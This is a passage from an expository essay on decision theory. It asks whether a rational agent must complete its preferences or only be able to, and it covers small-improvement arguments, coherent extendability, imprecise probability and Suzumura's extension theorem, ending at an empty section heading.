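# Preference gaps: must a rational agent fill them, or only be able to?

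## What a preference gap is, and two standards for judging it

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose given its beliefs and desires. It starts from preferences, which are comparisons of two options, such as two job offers, by how worth choosing the agent finds them. An agent has a preference gap when it neither prefers one of two options to the other nor is indifferent between them.

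Standard theory treats an agent with preference gaps as irrational. When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out their theory of utility in 1944, they asked the reader to picture an individual whose system of preferences is "all-embracing and complete". Cailloux and Destercke (2017) quote this passage in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, which reviews the grounds for dropping the assumption of completeness. But gaps are common in ordinary life, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Many theorists have therefore adopted a weaker standard, under which an agent may keep its gaps as long as it could fill them all without contradiction.

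### Preference, indifference and gap

Take two options, X and Y, and put two yes-or-no questions to the agent. Is X at least as good as Y? Is Y at least as good as X? "Good" here means good by the agent's own lights, and an agent that answers yes to the first question weakly prefers X to Y. The pair of answers fixes its attitude:

- one yes and one no: the agent strictly prefers the option that got the yes (from here on, plain "prefers" means this);
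- two yeses: the agent is indifferent, and the options are tied;
- two noes: the agent has a gap.

The definitions of strict preference and indifference come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither strictly prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The same entry gives the two classic conditions on a ranking. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, which rules out gaps. Transitivity requires that if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z.

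Whether preference gaps can exist depends on what a preference is. Many economists equate preference with choice. An agent with two options ends up with one of them, so on this view its preferences are automatically complete. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a judgement can be missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people in the world learning to read versus two more reaching the age of sixty, where many people will lack such a judgement. It is more reasonable to expect a complete ranking when all the options are investment portfolios.

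A difference in kind between goods does not by itself create a preference gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper is indifferent between the bundles and another has a gap, even though apples differ from oranges in the same way for both.

A record of an agent's preferences can be incomplete even when the preferences themselves are not. Election data may show only part of how a voter ranks the candidates. As *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) explains, researchers then treat the voter's ranking as incomplete, although the voter may have ranked everyone. An undecided person, by contrast, does have preference gaps, and so, arguably, does a committee whose members disagree.

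### A dollar as a test

Let A be a career as a lawyer and B a career as a clarinettist, an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz popularized in 1986. Let A+ be A plus one dollar. The agent prefers A+ to A, as nearly anyone would, but has a preference gap between A and B and another between A+ and B.

An onlooker might suspect that the agent is simply indifferent between the two careers. The extra dollar tells the two attitudes apart:

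1. Suppose that the agent is indifferent between A and B.
2. It prefers A+ to A.
3. Whatever it prefers to A, it must also prefer to anything tied with A. So it prefers A+ to B.
4. But it does not prefer A+ to B. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and since the agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, it has a gap between them.

Adding a dollar to one of two options breaks indifference between them but not a preference gap. Someone who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday might be indifferent or might have a gap, and an observer can't tell which from those choices alone. If we then offer A+ (A plus a dollar) instead of A, an indifferent person should choose it every time, while someone with a gap may still sometimes choose B.

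Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Ronald de Sousa first stated it in full in 1974. In his example, a woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and still has none when the sum rises to $1,500. Ruth Chang later made the argument with a legal career, the same career with $1,000 more in salary, and a career in philosophy.

The argument depends on step 3, which is a fragment of transitivity: if X is better than Y, and Y is tied with Z, then X is better than Z. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) examines the exact dependence, and also considers small worsenings and small changes that leave an option exactly as good as before. Each kind of change yields an argument for a gap, and each argument is valid precisely when its own fragment of transitivity holds among the three options. Full transitivity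 makes all of them valid.

They also prove a result about Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that bans only strict cycles. A strict cycle is a loop of weak preferences, at least one of which is strict. If the agent's preferences contain no strict cycle, the dollar test still proves that there is a gap somewhere among A, A+ and B, though it may no longer show which pair has it.

The test cannot prove a gap to someone who doubts transitivity. Suppose an observer knows only that the agent prefers A+ to A and has no strict preference between B and either of them. For all the observer knows, the agent is indifferent between A and B and also between B and A+. That ranking is complete but violates transitivity. It contains no loop made up entirely of strict preferences, so there are still best choices in the ordinary sense, options the agent weakly prefers to every other (here, B and A+).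 For this reason van Hees and colleagues deny that small improvements establish incompleteness on their own.

They also point out that the complete ranking contains a strict cycle, in which A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is better than A. An agent with that ranking could accept B for A+ and then A for B, and end up a dollar poorer. The ranking with gaps has no such cycle. So if the dollar test exposes a problem for rational choice, they argue, it may do so only when the ranking is complete. Their argument holds for an agent that swaps only for things it finds at least as good as what it has, but an agent that will also swap across a gap could lose the same dollar.

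Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, takes the logical point further by reversing the argument. If we keep the same judgements about A, A+ and B but assume completeness instead of transitivity, it follows that A and B are tied and that transitivity fails. One can also reject the judgements themselves. Donald Regan held that a fully rational agent in such a case would only be uncertain how the options compare. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity. That seems the better choice here too, and both standards below assume it. The dollar test gives no reason to accept transitivity, but it shows anyone who already accepts it that a gap and a tie are different things.

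### The five completions

A completion of an agent's preferences is a complete and transitive ranking that preserves all of the agent's strict preferences and indifferences. In the example, the agent has made only one comparison, preferring A+ to A, so each completion keeps that order and puts B in one of five places.

| Place of B | Ranking, best first | A number for B, if A+ is 1 and A is 0 |
|---|---|---|
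| Above both | B, then A+, then A | 2 |
| Tied with A+ | B and A+ together, then A | 1 |
| Between them | A+, then B, then A | ½ |
| Tied with A | A+, then A and B together | 0 |
| Below both | A+, then A, then B | −1 |

The numbers are utilities, and only their order matters. Giving B 200 instead of 2 would produce the same ranking. One reason theorists have wanted completeness is that, for a finite set of options, a single scale of this kind can represent an agent's weak preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive.

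The agent cannot fill its two gaps independently. Each gap can be filled in three ways (B better, B worse, or a tie), which makes nine combinations, but four of them break transitivity. If B is tied with A, for instance, B must be worse than A+. One of the four failures is to call both gaps ties, which is the most tempting shortcut because the agent has no preference either way. A would then be tied with B and B with A+, so A and A+ would have to be tied, but the agent prefers A+.

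Indifference, then, commits an agent to more than a gap does. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) makes the same observation in work on the French system for assigning students to university places. It treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information, so a declared tie is more constraining than incomparability. "Lack of information" fits a student who has not filled in the form better than it fits someone who has thought about law and the clarinet for years and still has no preference.

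### Two standards

Completeness and transitivity together require the agent in the example to adopt one of the five rankings. The agent may adopt any of them, but having none is a failure of rationality by this standard.

Coherent extendability requires only that the list not be empty. The agent may go on preferring A+ to A and having no view about B, because at least one ranking would fill the gaps without breaking any rule that binds a rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Richard Jeffrey and reports that most decision theorists accept it. With transitivity as the only rule, the example has five completions, and each further rule can eliminate some of them.

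Every agent with a complete and transitive ranking also meets coherent extendability, since its ranking is its own completion. The converse is false, because the agent with two gaps in the example meets coherent extendability and fails only completeness. Coherent extendability still rules out some agents, such as the one that declared both gaps to be ties. A completion of its ranking would have to keep the two ties and also keep A+ above A, and no transitive ranking does both. That agent therefore fails both standards, even though it has an answer for every pair.

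The idea behind coherent extendability is easier to see with beliefs. Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at noon and has no opinion on whether it has a dining car. Her beliefs are consistent, and would remain so if she added either the belief that it has one or the belief that it doesn't. Few would call her irrational for adding neither. Logicians similarly distinguish a consistent theory, from which no contradiction follows, from a complete one, which settles every statement in its language. By Lindenbaum's lemma, every consistent theory can be extended to one that is both consistent and complete. Logicians do not conclude from this that an incomplete theory is defective.

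In the parallel, the agent's preferences replace the beliefs and a completion replaces the complete theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) generalise this in *Abstract rationality* to beliefs, preferences, intentions and any other attitudes. They call a set of attitudes consistent if some fully rational set contains it. An agent can then rationally hold all the attitudes in the set, though it may need to hold others too. Their framework leaves open whether a rational agent needs a preference between every two options, so the parallel explains coherent extendability but does not prove it. An obvious objection to the parallel is that the traveller can leave the dining car an open question until she boards, while someone offered two careers has to do something, even if that is only letting both offers lapse.

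Dietrich and colleagues distinguish a further condition, closedness, which requires holding every attitude that one's existing attitudes rationally entail. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, should believe that the match is off. Similarly, if an agent prefers B to A+ and A+ to A but has never compared B with A, its only completion puts B above A. The missing comparison is forced, because it is the same in every completion. The two gaps in the running example are open, because different completions fill them differently.

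### Mending a conflict

The difference between the standards matters most when an agent's preferences contradict each other. Suppose the agent that called both gaps ties notices the contradiction. It could withdraw both ties, which returns it to the running example, with two gaps, five completions and no contradiction. It could withdraw only the tie between B and A+, but this leaves a single completion, with A+ on top and A and B tied, so the agent can fill the new gap only by preferring A+ to B. Or it could adopt one of the five complete rankings directly.

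A theorem by Dietrich and colleagues suggests that removing a conflict differs from filling a gap, and that neither is a matter of drawing conclusions. They adopt the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, on which a person follows a rule to form a new attitude from ones already held. Such reasoning can reach every entailed attitude without creating a conflict. It cannot remove a conflict, because it only adds attitudes. No set of rules can fill all the gaps for every consistent agent without making some of those agents inconsistent. A rule that produces a preference for B over A would cause no conflict in the running example, but it would cause one in an agent that already prefers A to B. The rule cannot apply only to agents that lack that preference, because on Broome's account the absence of a preference can never serve as a premise.

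The result depends on this narrow account. They acknowledge that the obstacle to filling gaps disappears if a reasoner may pick freely among several permitted conclusions. On either account, removing a conflict requires an agent to give something up, and filling an open gap requires it to settle on an answer that its other preferences do not determine. Must an agent that discovers and fixes a conflict in its preferences also fill its gaps?

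## The case for requiring only that gaps could be filled, and the case for filling them

Whether an agent that has repaired its preferences must also fill its gaps depends on how much rationality requires beyond consistency. People who reject completeness may have any of three requirements in mind, and they often run them together:

- existence: at least one completion of the agent's preferences exists;
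- acceptance: the agent makes every forced comparison, that is, every comparison on which all its completions agree;
- adoption: the agent in time takes one of its completions as its own ranking.

Strictly speaking, coherent extendability is only the existence condition. The agent that prefers A+ to A and has no view about B also meets acceptance, since its five completions agree only that A+ beats A, but it does not meet adoption. An agent that has consistent preferences but has not made a forced comparison meets existence and fails acceptance. Adoption brings back completeness as a goal for the agent rather than a starting requirement.

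### Jeffrey's fragments

Clark Glymour defined a Bayesian as someone who thinks, among other things, that an ideally rational person has a definite probability for every sentence of a rich language. In his reply, *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Richard Jeffrey called this a "superhuman completeness" and denied that Bayesians need it. He thought a definite probability function does for degrees of belief what a complete theory does for logic. No human reaches such a completion, but it serves to show that the beliefs people do have are consistent.

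Jeffrey took the supporting result from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. If a person assigns probabilities to some sentences, no set of bets at those odds can guarantee her a loss if and only if the assignment extends to a probability function on the whole language. Jeffrey's example has a person who gives one proposition a probability of 0.3 and another 0.8. Suppose the first is that it rains tomorrow and the second is that her train is late. Nothing commits her to a particular probability for both happening, but if she assigns one, it must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. It cannot exceed 0.3 because both happening requires rain. It cannot fall below 0.1 because the train is on time with probability 0.2, so rain with an on-time train can account for at most 0.2 of the 0.3 probability of rain.

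Suppose she gives the conjunction a probability of 0.05, and will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 at a price equal to her probability. A bookmaker sells her the rain ticket and the late-train ticket for $1.10 in total and buys a ticket on both from her for 5 cents, so she has paid $1.05 on balance. If both things happen, she collects $2 and owes $1. If only one happens, she collects $1, and if neither happens, she gets nothing. She loses at least 5 cents whatever happens. If she had put no price on the conjunction, nobody could have guaranteed her this loss. This is a good argument for existence, at least for beliefs.

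The same prices give weaker support to acceptance, because someone who merely fails acceptance can miss a sure gain, whereas someone who fails existence can end up with a sure loss. Suppose she has never thought about the conjunction, and a stranger offers her the ticket on both for 5 cents. If she declines, she loses nothing, but she could have bought it, sold the other two tickets at her own prices, and made at least 5 cents for certain.

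Jeffrey treated preferences in the same way. He said that people's actual rankings are fragments, and gave a small example in which two short rankings share only a neutral point. One ranking puts a piece of good news, X, above the neutral point and the denial of X below it. The other puts a different piece of good news, Y, above the neutral point. The agent therefore prefers Y to the denial of X, but nothing settles how X compares with Y. Jeffrey identified the agent's state of belief with the set of all probability functions that fit such fragments. Whatever all these functions agree on is then part of the agent's state by definition, so an agent described in this way cannot fail acceptance.

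Jeffrey saw less reason to actually fill the gaps. If you will learn tomorrow how often some kind of event occurs, and nothing you do today depends on it, he thought you may as well wait rather than work out your present degrees of belief. He added that people cannot adopt opinions gratuitously even if they want to. The law permits chain mail on city buses, but hardly anyone wears it, and likewise a theory that permits any consistent set of opinions does not lead people to pick opinions at random. This is a remark about human psychology, though, and it leaves open what an agent that could adopt opinions at will ought to do. The argument for waiting also covers only cases in which no decision is due.

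### Kaplan's axiom

Mark Kaplan wrote the idea into an axiom on preferences, which he called Modest Connectedness. As Adrian Piper sets it out in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the axiom covers what Kaplan called well-mannered states of affairs, which are, roughly, gambles for sums of money. There must be a non-empty set of ways of assigning a cash value to every such gamble, and each assignment must obey Kaplan's other rules, for instance that a package of gambles is worth the sum of its parts. The agent is indifferent between two gambles exactly when every assignment in the set values them equally. It prefers one to the other exactly when no assignment values it lower and at least one values it higher.

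The words "non-empty" make this axiom a version of existence. "Just in case" adds acceptance, because it makes the condition run in both directions. If every assignment values a bet on rain above a bet on snow, an agent that has formed no preference between the two violates the axiom. The axiom does not include adoption, because it allows the set to shrink to a single assignment but does not require it.

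Kaplan also held that being more confident of one hypothesis than of another means preferring a $1 bet on the first to a $1 bet on the second. On this view, a preference gap between the bets is also a confidence gap between the hypotheses.

### Why leave a gap open?

In *In defense of modest probabilism*, Kaplan (2010) objects that the orthodox view, which requires a precise probability for everything, often demands more precision than the evidence warrants. He had earlier called this "the sin of false precision", a phrase Elga reports while defending the orthodox view in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. Elga also cites James Joyce, who holds that imprecise degrees of belief are the proper response to unspecific evidence. Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) also requires extendability instead of completeness, so he agrees with Jeffrey that a way of filling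 the gaps need only exist.

For Isaac Levi, a gap is a suspended judgement, which further inquiry may end. Orthodox Bayesians can accept that people have exact probabilities they are unable to state to three decimal places. Levi made the stronger claim that there may be no exact number to state, and that the person may be right not to have one. In a passage that Elga quotes, Levi says that a precise judgement on the available evidence can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Jeffrey noticed that he and Levi represented belief by the same sets of probability functions, and was amused that Levi called the result un-Bayesian.

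Levi extended this treatment from beliefs to values. He allowed that an agent may have to choose before inquiry has settled the conflict, and that it then chooses with its judgement still suspended. Having to choose by a deadline does not close the gap, though further inquiry may, so Levi does not accept adoption as a general duty. Paul Weirich gives a related reason in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*. A probability that is imprecise for lack of information may rightly stay imprecise however long the agent reflects, and so may a utility that is imprecise for lack of experience. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot work out how much she would like it just by thinking.

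Lack of evidence does not obviously explain the gap between law and the clarinet. The agent may know all it needs to know about both careers and still find that they serve different values. Bales and colleagues start from cases like this. Orthodox theory covers only agents with complete preferences, so it gives no advice to people who consider two goods incommensurate in value. Bales and colleagues take this as a reason to revise the theory.

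Coherent extendability is easier to defend if a gap is a missing judgement, because a completion then shows how the agent could supply it. But an agent may instead hold that neither career is better and that they are not equally good either. Every completion contradicts that view, because each one puts B above A, below it or level with it, so it is unclear why it should matter to such an agent that the completed ranking is consistent. One can answer that a completion only tests the preferences the agent does have, in the way that a model of an incomplete theory tests its consistency without being its intended interpretation. That seems right, but it makes extendability look less like a description of what the agent is aiming at. The parallel with unfinished belief works much better for Levi's suspended judgements than for a settled view that the options are incommensurable.

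A third reason concerns the agent's limits. Bradley's draft *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) regards standard theory as essentially correct for an agent in "opinionated equilibrium", one that has reached a judgement on everything relevant to its decision and thought through all the implications. People rarely reach this state, because limited time and skill make it impossible, and in Bradley's view undesirable, for them to form attitudes to every contingency. He thinks we are surely not required to have opinions about everything. For agents like us, he looks for foundations in preferences whose gaps could be filled coherently. He then compares two ways such agents can decide, by making up their minds or by using a decision rule that works without a complete ranking.

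Bradley's reason excuses more gaps than a lack of evidence does. He says that people cannot, and should not try to, think through all the logical consequences of what they believe. Forced comparisons, those on which all of an agent's completions agree, are such consequences. If limited time excuses an agent from filling open gaps, it should also excuse the agent from working out every forced comparison.

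The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing preference logic, notes that people do not need complete preferences in many everyday cases. For example, someone choosing one of five objects who prefers one of them to each of the others can choose it without ranking the other four.

### Incompleteness as the place where reasoning starts

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2009), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler agree that an agent may begin with gaps, but they think it should not end with them. They have in mind an official working out an environmental policy with advisers. She has no ready-made preferences and is trying to form some. "Well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data," they write. If her reasoning doesn't produce a complete ranking, she is left undecided. She will still do something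 in the end, and her careful partial ranking may have little to do with what she does.

They therefore give the official two rankings. One option is objectively at least as good as another if she can convince others that it is, given her own goals. It is subjectively at least as good if others cannot convince her that she is wrong to treat it that way. They compare the objective ranking to a criminal trial, in which the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and many questions remain unsettled. The subjective ranking is more like a civil case, in which the court has no obvious default and must rule for one side.

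Both rankings use a single set of priors, which are the probability distributions that the official cannot rule out. Write C for the set and E for an option's expected utility under a prior p. Then:

- f is objectively at least as good as g if E(f) ≥ E(g) for every p in C;
- f is subjectively at least as good as g if the lowest value of E(f) over C is at least as high as the lowest value of E(g) over C.

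Suppose the official knows only that the probability of a wet year lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A wet-year policy yields 100 units of utility in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and a dry-year policy does the reverse.

| Option | Expected utility if wet has probability 0.3 | If wet has probability 0.7 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year policy | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Dry-year policy | 70 | 30 | 30 |
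| A sure 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A sure 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fair coin toss between the two policies | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Her objective ranking has gaps between the two policies and between each policy and the sure 40. The coin toss is better than the sure 40 under every prior, so she can defend that comparison to anyone. Her subjective ranking fills the gaps by comparing each option's lowest value across the priors, so the two policies tie and both rank below the sure 40.

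Two axioms connect the rankings. Under Consistency, if one option is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good. Under Caution, if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a sure thing, then the sure thing is subjectively at least as good as the uncertain option. These axioms and standard conditions on each ranking all hold exactly when one set of priors and one utility function generate both rankings in the way just described.

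The cautious ranking is complete and transitive, but it need not be a completion of the objective ranking. For example, the wet-year policy is at least as good as the sure 30 under every prior and better under nearly all of them, so the official strictly prefers it by the yes-or-no test, but the two are tied in the cautious ranking. Gilboa and colleagues accept this and deny that her advisers have convinced her that the policy is better, since for all she knows the probability of a wet year is exactly 0.3. Kaplan's axiom similarly lets an agent prefer one gamble to another even though some assignments in the set value them equally.

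The official's caution also leads her to violate the axiom of independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. She ranks the two policies equally, but the tie disappears when each is mixed half and half with the wet-year policy. The wet-year policy mixed with itself is unchanged, with a lowest value of 30, while the dry-year policy becomes the coin toss, with a lowest value of 50. Gilboa and colleagues defend her by saying that she called the policies equal only by default, and that nobody should build a theory on a default.

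They acknowledge that Caution is extreme. If the official cannot rule out any distribution, Caution makes her refuse an option that gains in every state but one and loses slightly in that one. As an alternative, they suggest that she pick a single prior from the set and maximise expected utility with it. If she picked a probability of 0.5 for a wet year, she would keep her strict preference for the wet-year policy over the sure 30 and also satisfy independence. But Kaplan objects to this kind of invented precision.

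The model covers only gaps that come from uncertainty, because it assumes that the official can rank all sure outcomes. It does not cover a diner at a familiar restaurant who knows exactly what the steak and the lobster are like but can't decide which she wants. The choice between the two careers is more like the diner's choice than the one involving wet and dry years. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that their two notions of rationality may also apply to gaps of taste, but their theorem does not cover those gaps.

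Chrisoula Andreou argued in 2005 that incommensurable options are compatible with complete preferences, and that a rational agent should rank even the incommensurable options it faces. Incommensurability concerns which rankings the options' values support, not which preferences the agent has, so someone can hold that neither career is better and still prefer the clarinet. This makes sense if a preference is a stance that an agent takes for the purposes of choosing. But if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, as most philosophers hold, the clarinettist contradicts herself.

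### What the charge of arbitrariness supports

Levi and Kaplan both argue that when an agent's grounds leave several completions open, settling on one would be arbitrary, so the agent need not settle. This is an attractive argument against completeness, but it is less clear whether it supports the requirements that are supposed to replace completeness.

The charge of arbitrariness doesn't support existence, the requirement that the gaps could be filled. It explains only why one might require nothing more. The agent that called both of its gaps ties is at fault for inconsistency, whether or not inventing a ranking is arbitrary. The case for existence has to come from somewhere else, such as the sure loss in the betting example. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) offers a more general basis, on which a set of attitudes is coherent if and only if, and because, all of them could fit the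 world together.

Forced comparisons are never arbitrary, since the agent would reach the same answer whichever completion it picked. An agent that fails acceptance therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that the missing comparison would be arbitrary. But it may not need that excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a common reason for rejecting completeness: rationality constrains the judgements an agent holds but does not require it to hold any. Taken literally, this excuses the agent from forced comparisons too, so people who give that reason and also require acceptance, as Kaplan's axiom does, need a further argument. The most promising one is that the agent already has the grounds it needs. Gilboa and colleagues say of the objective ranking that a good argument for preferring f to g and another for preferring g to h can be joined into an argument for preferring f to h.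 That is a reason to make the comparison once the question comes up, but hardly a reason to have made all such comparisons in advance.

The argument from arbitrariness is meant to show that a rational agent need not adopt any completion of their preferences, but it is missing a step. It shows that no particular completion is required, yet the agent might still be required to adopt one or another. A committee, for example, must fix some hour for its meeting even if nothing favours ten o'clock over eleven. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a rational agent never has to form an attitude that the grounds for it do not determine.

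The premise is very plausible for beliefs. Someone who settles on a probability of 0.5 for a wet year, with no evidence to favour it over 0.4, claims more about the weather than she knows. The premise is less plausible for preferences of Andreou's kind, since an agent that decides to prefer the clarinet need not claim that the clarinet is better. In work on welfare economics, Johanna Thoma says that standard theory requires agents to adopt precise preferences, but that it is a fallacy to infer that their true welfare can be measured precisely. By the same reasoning, a defender of adoption can admit that the choice of completion is arbitrary and that the completion is no evidence of what was good for the agent before it chose.

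The remaining disagreement is then about what happens when the agent has to choose. On Levi's account, the agent can pick one option and go on suspending judgement. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an official who admits that her earlier decisions were arbitrary and asks why she should build on them. Her adviser replies that having made them "indicates a certain commitment". If that is right, an agent could begin with all its gaps and fill them one choice at a time. Suppose the agent picks B over A+ and treats that choice as a preference. Because it already prefers A+ to A, it must then prefer B to A, so both gaps are closed. If it picks A+ over B instead, the gap between A and B remains, and the agent can leave it open until it faces that choice.

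## When a ranking with gaps can be completed

An agent can use coherent extendability to excuse its gaps only if at least one completion exists. In the choice between law and the clarinet, we can check this by writing out the five candidates, but the number of candidates can grow quickly with the number of options. Counting those with ties, there are 13 complete and transitive rankings of three options and 102,247,563 of ten. We don't need to list them if transitivity is the only rule a completion must obey, because a completion then exists exactly when the agent's preferences contain no strict cycle.

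Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every strict partial order extends to a total order. A strict partial order is a transitive set of strict preferences in which no option ranks above itself. A total order ranks every two different options and has no ties. The theorem therefore covers agents that have gaps but are never indifferent. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow stated, without proof, that every preorder extends to a total preorder, which allows for indifference. A preorder is a transitive ranking in which each option is at least as good as itself. It can contain both ties and gaps, while a total preorder has no gaps. Bengt Hansson proved Arrow's version in 1968, building on Szpilrajn's theorem.

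Both theorems assume transitive preferences, but they don't need to. Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that a ranking with no strict cycle has a completion even if it is not transitive, and that a ranking with a strict cycle has none. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove both halves in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. The second half makes the result especially useful because it shows that the absence of strict cycles is necessary as well as sufficient for a completion, whereas transitivity is only sufficient. Bossert (2018), in *Suzumura-consistent relations*, calls the absence of strict cycles a "clear and unambiguous dividing line".

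### What a completion has to preserve

A completion must keep every strict preference strict. Without this rule, a ranking that ties all the options would count as a completion of any preferences, so coherent extendability would rule out nobody. Even an agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pass, because the all-tied ranking makes X at least as good as Y, Y as Z, and Z as X.

### Completing a finite ranking in three steps

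Suppose someone planning a holiday is choosing among five cities. She prefers Lisbon to Porto and Rome to Bergen. She is indifferent between Porto and Oslo, and between Oslo and Bergen. She has ranked four of the ten possible pairs and left six unranked. She can complete her ranking as follows.

1. Add every comparison that follows by transitivity. Whenever a chain of weak preferences leads from one city to another, the first is at least as good as the second. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
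2. Merge tied options. Porto, Oslo and Bergen are now all tied with one another, so they become a single item, which leaves three items and no ties.
3. Sort the items. Put at the top any item that no other item beats, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Lisbon and Rome both qualify for first place. Whichever she takes first, the other comes second and the three merged cities come last.

After the first step, only one pair is left for her to decide.

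| Status | Pairs |
|---|---|
| She ranked them herself | Lisbon over Porto; Rome over Bergen; Porto tied with Oslo; Oslo tied with Bergen |
| They follow by transitivity | Lisbon over Oslo; Lisbon over Bergen; Rome over Porto; Rome over Oslo; Porto tied with Bergen |
| Still a gap | Lisbon and Rome |

The sorting step adds no new ties, so it yields two of her three completions. She gets the third, with Lisbon and Rome tied, if in each round she takes all the unbeaten items and ties them.

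You can sort a finite ranking with gaps into a complete list by repeatedly removing an item that no remaining item beats. Such an item always exists. If you start from any remaining item and keep moving to one that beats it, you never return to an earlier item, because by transitivity that item would then beat itself. Since there are finitely many items, you must end at one that no remaining item beats. The list respects every strict preference, because an item is removed only after everything that beats it. In graph theory, with an arrow from each better item to each worse one, the list is called a topological order, which is the subject of nLab's *linear extension of a partial order*.

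Merging tied cities also preserves her strict preferences. If two cities are tied after the first step and she prefers a third city to one of them, she also prefers it to the other. Only the first step can lose a strict preference, because adding a comparison can turn it into a tie. This happens when she prefers X to Y and a chain of weak preferences leads from Y back to X, forming a strict cycle. If there is no strict cycle, all three steps preserve every strict preference.

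### Why a strict cycle blocks every completion

Suppose that the holidaymaker also prefers Oslo to Lisbon. She then has a strict cycle, because she prefers Lisbon to Porto, is indifferent between Porto and Oslo, and prefers Oslo to Lisbon. If she runs the three steps, the first one makes Porto at least as good as Lisbon, by way of Oslo. The procedure still produces a ranking, with Rome on top and the other four cities level, but it erases her preferences for Lisbon over Porto and for Oslo over Lisbon. The first step therefore also tests for strict cycles, since she has one if any of her strict preferences has become a tie.

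An agent cannot complete her ranking by any method if it contains a loop in which X₁ is at least as good as X₂, X₂ is at least as good as X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, but she strictly prefers Xₙ to X₁. A completion must be transitive, so it would rank X₁ at least as good as Xₙ. That contradicts her strict preference for Xₙ over X₁, which a completion must preserve.

1. It keeps all the weak preferences along the loop.
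2. It is transitive, so in it X₁ is at least as good as Xₙ.
3. It also keeps the strict preference for Xₙ over X₁, so in it X₁ is not at least as good as Xₙ.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the ranking cannot be completed. The agent has to withdraw or change at least one of the comparisons in the loop, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

### Why checking small groups is not enough

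A complete ranking is transitive exactly when it has no strict cycle. Suppose X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z. If the ranking is complete, either X is at least as good as Z, as transitivity requires, or Z is strictly better than X, which creates a strict cycle. This argument uses only three options at a time, so a complete ranking with a strict cycle of any length also has one among some three options, and an observer can find the fault by checking triples.

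This shortcut fails for rankings with gaps. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) gives an example with four options, where the agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, and has ranked no other pair. Any three of the options can be ranked consistently with these preferences, but all four cannot. The same holds for longer loops. With a hundred options, each preferred only to the next, we could remove any one and complete the ranking of the other ninety-nine. An agent with many gaps can therefore have a conflict that no small sample of its preferences would reveal, although the three-step procedure will find it.

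Other weakenings of transitivity do not correctly separate the rankings that can be completed from those that cannot. One popular condition, quasi-transitivity, requires only that strict preferences be transitive. The agent that prefers A+ to A and calls B tied with both satisfies it, since it has just one strict preference, but its ranking has a strict cycle and cannot be completed. An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and has not compared X with Z, violates quasi-transitivity, but its ranking can be completed. Bossert and Suzumura conclude that quasi-transitivity has nothing to do with whether a ranking can be completed.

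### Forced comparisons and open gaps

The only way to complete that last agent's ranking is to put X first, Y second and Z third, so X over Z is a forced comparison. The agent's preferences are not transitive, because transitivity would require it to rank X over Z already. They are Suzumura consistent, because they contain no loops.

In a transitive ranking, by contrast, every gap is open. Curello and Sinander prove this as a corollary of Suzumura's theorem, and Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, had relied on the same fact for rankings without ties. Suppose a transitive ranking has a gap between X and Y, and add a strict preference for X over Y. Any strict cycle this created would have to use the new preference, so a chain of old preferences would have to lead from Y back to X. But the old ranking was transitive, so Y would already have been at least as good as X, and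 there would have been no gap. The enlarged ranking therefore has no strict cycle, and by Suzumura's theorem it has a completion, in which X beats Y. The same argument with X and Y swapped gives a completion in which Y beats X.

The corollary and the three-step procedure together show that, when transitivity is the only rule, the forced comparisons are exactly the ones that the first step adds. Every completion is transitive, so it contains every comparison that follows by transitivity. No other comparison is forced, because once the agent has added those, it can fill each remaining gap in either direction. The holidaymaker began with six unranked pairs, of which five were forced and one was open.

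Existence, acceptance and adoption, the three requirements that people who reject completeness may have in mind, now have exact counterparts.

| What the agent must do | What this requires of its preferences, if transitivity is the only rule |
|---|---|
| Have at least one completion | No strict cycle |
| Also make every forced comparison | Transitivity |
| Also adopt one completion as its own ranking | Transitivity and completeness |

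The table shows that transitivity requires more than coherent extendability does, yet economists and philosophers often drop completeness and keep transitivity as if it were the minimal requirement. Anyone who accepts Bradley's excuse of limited time should require only Suzumura consistency, which does not require an agent to have made the comparisons that its other preferences force.

### Filling several gaps at once

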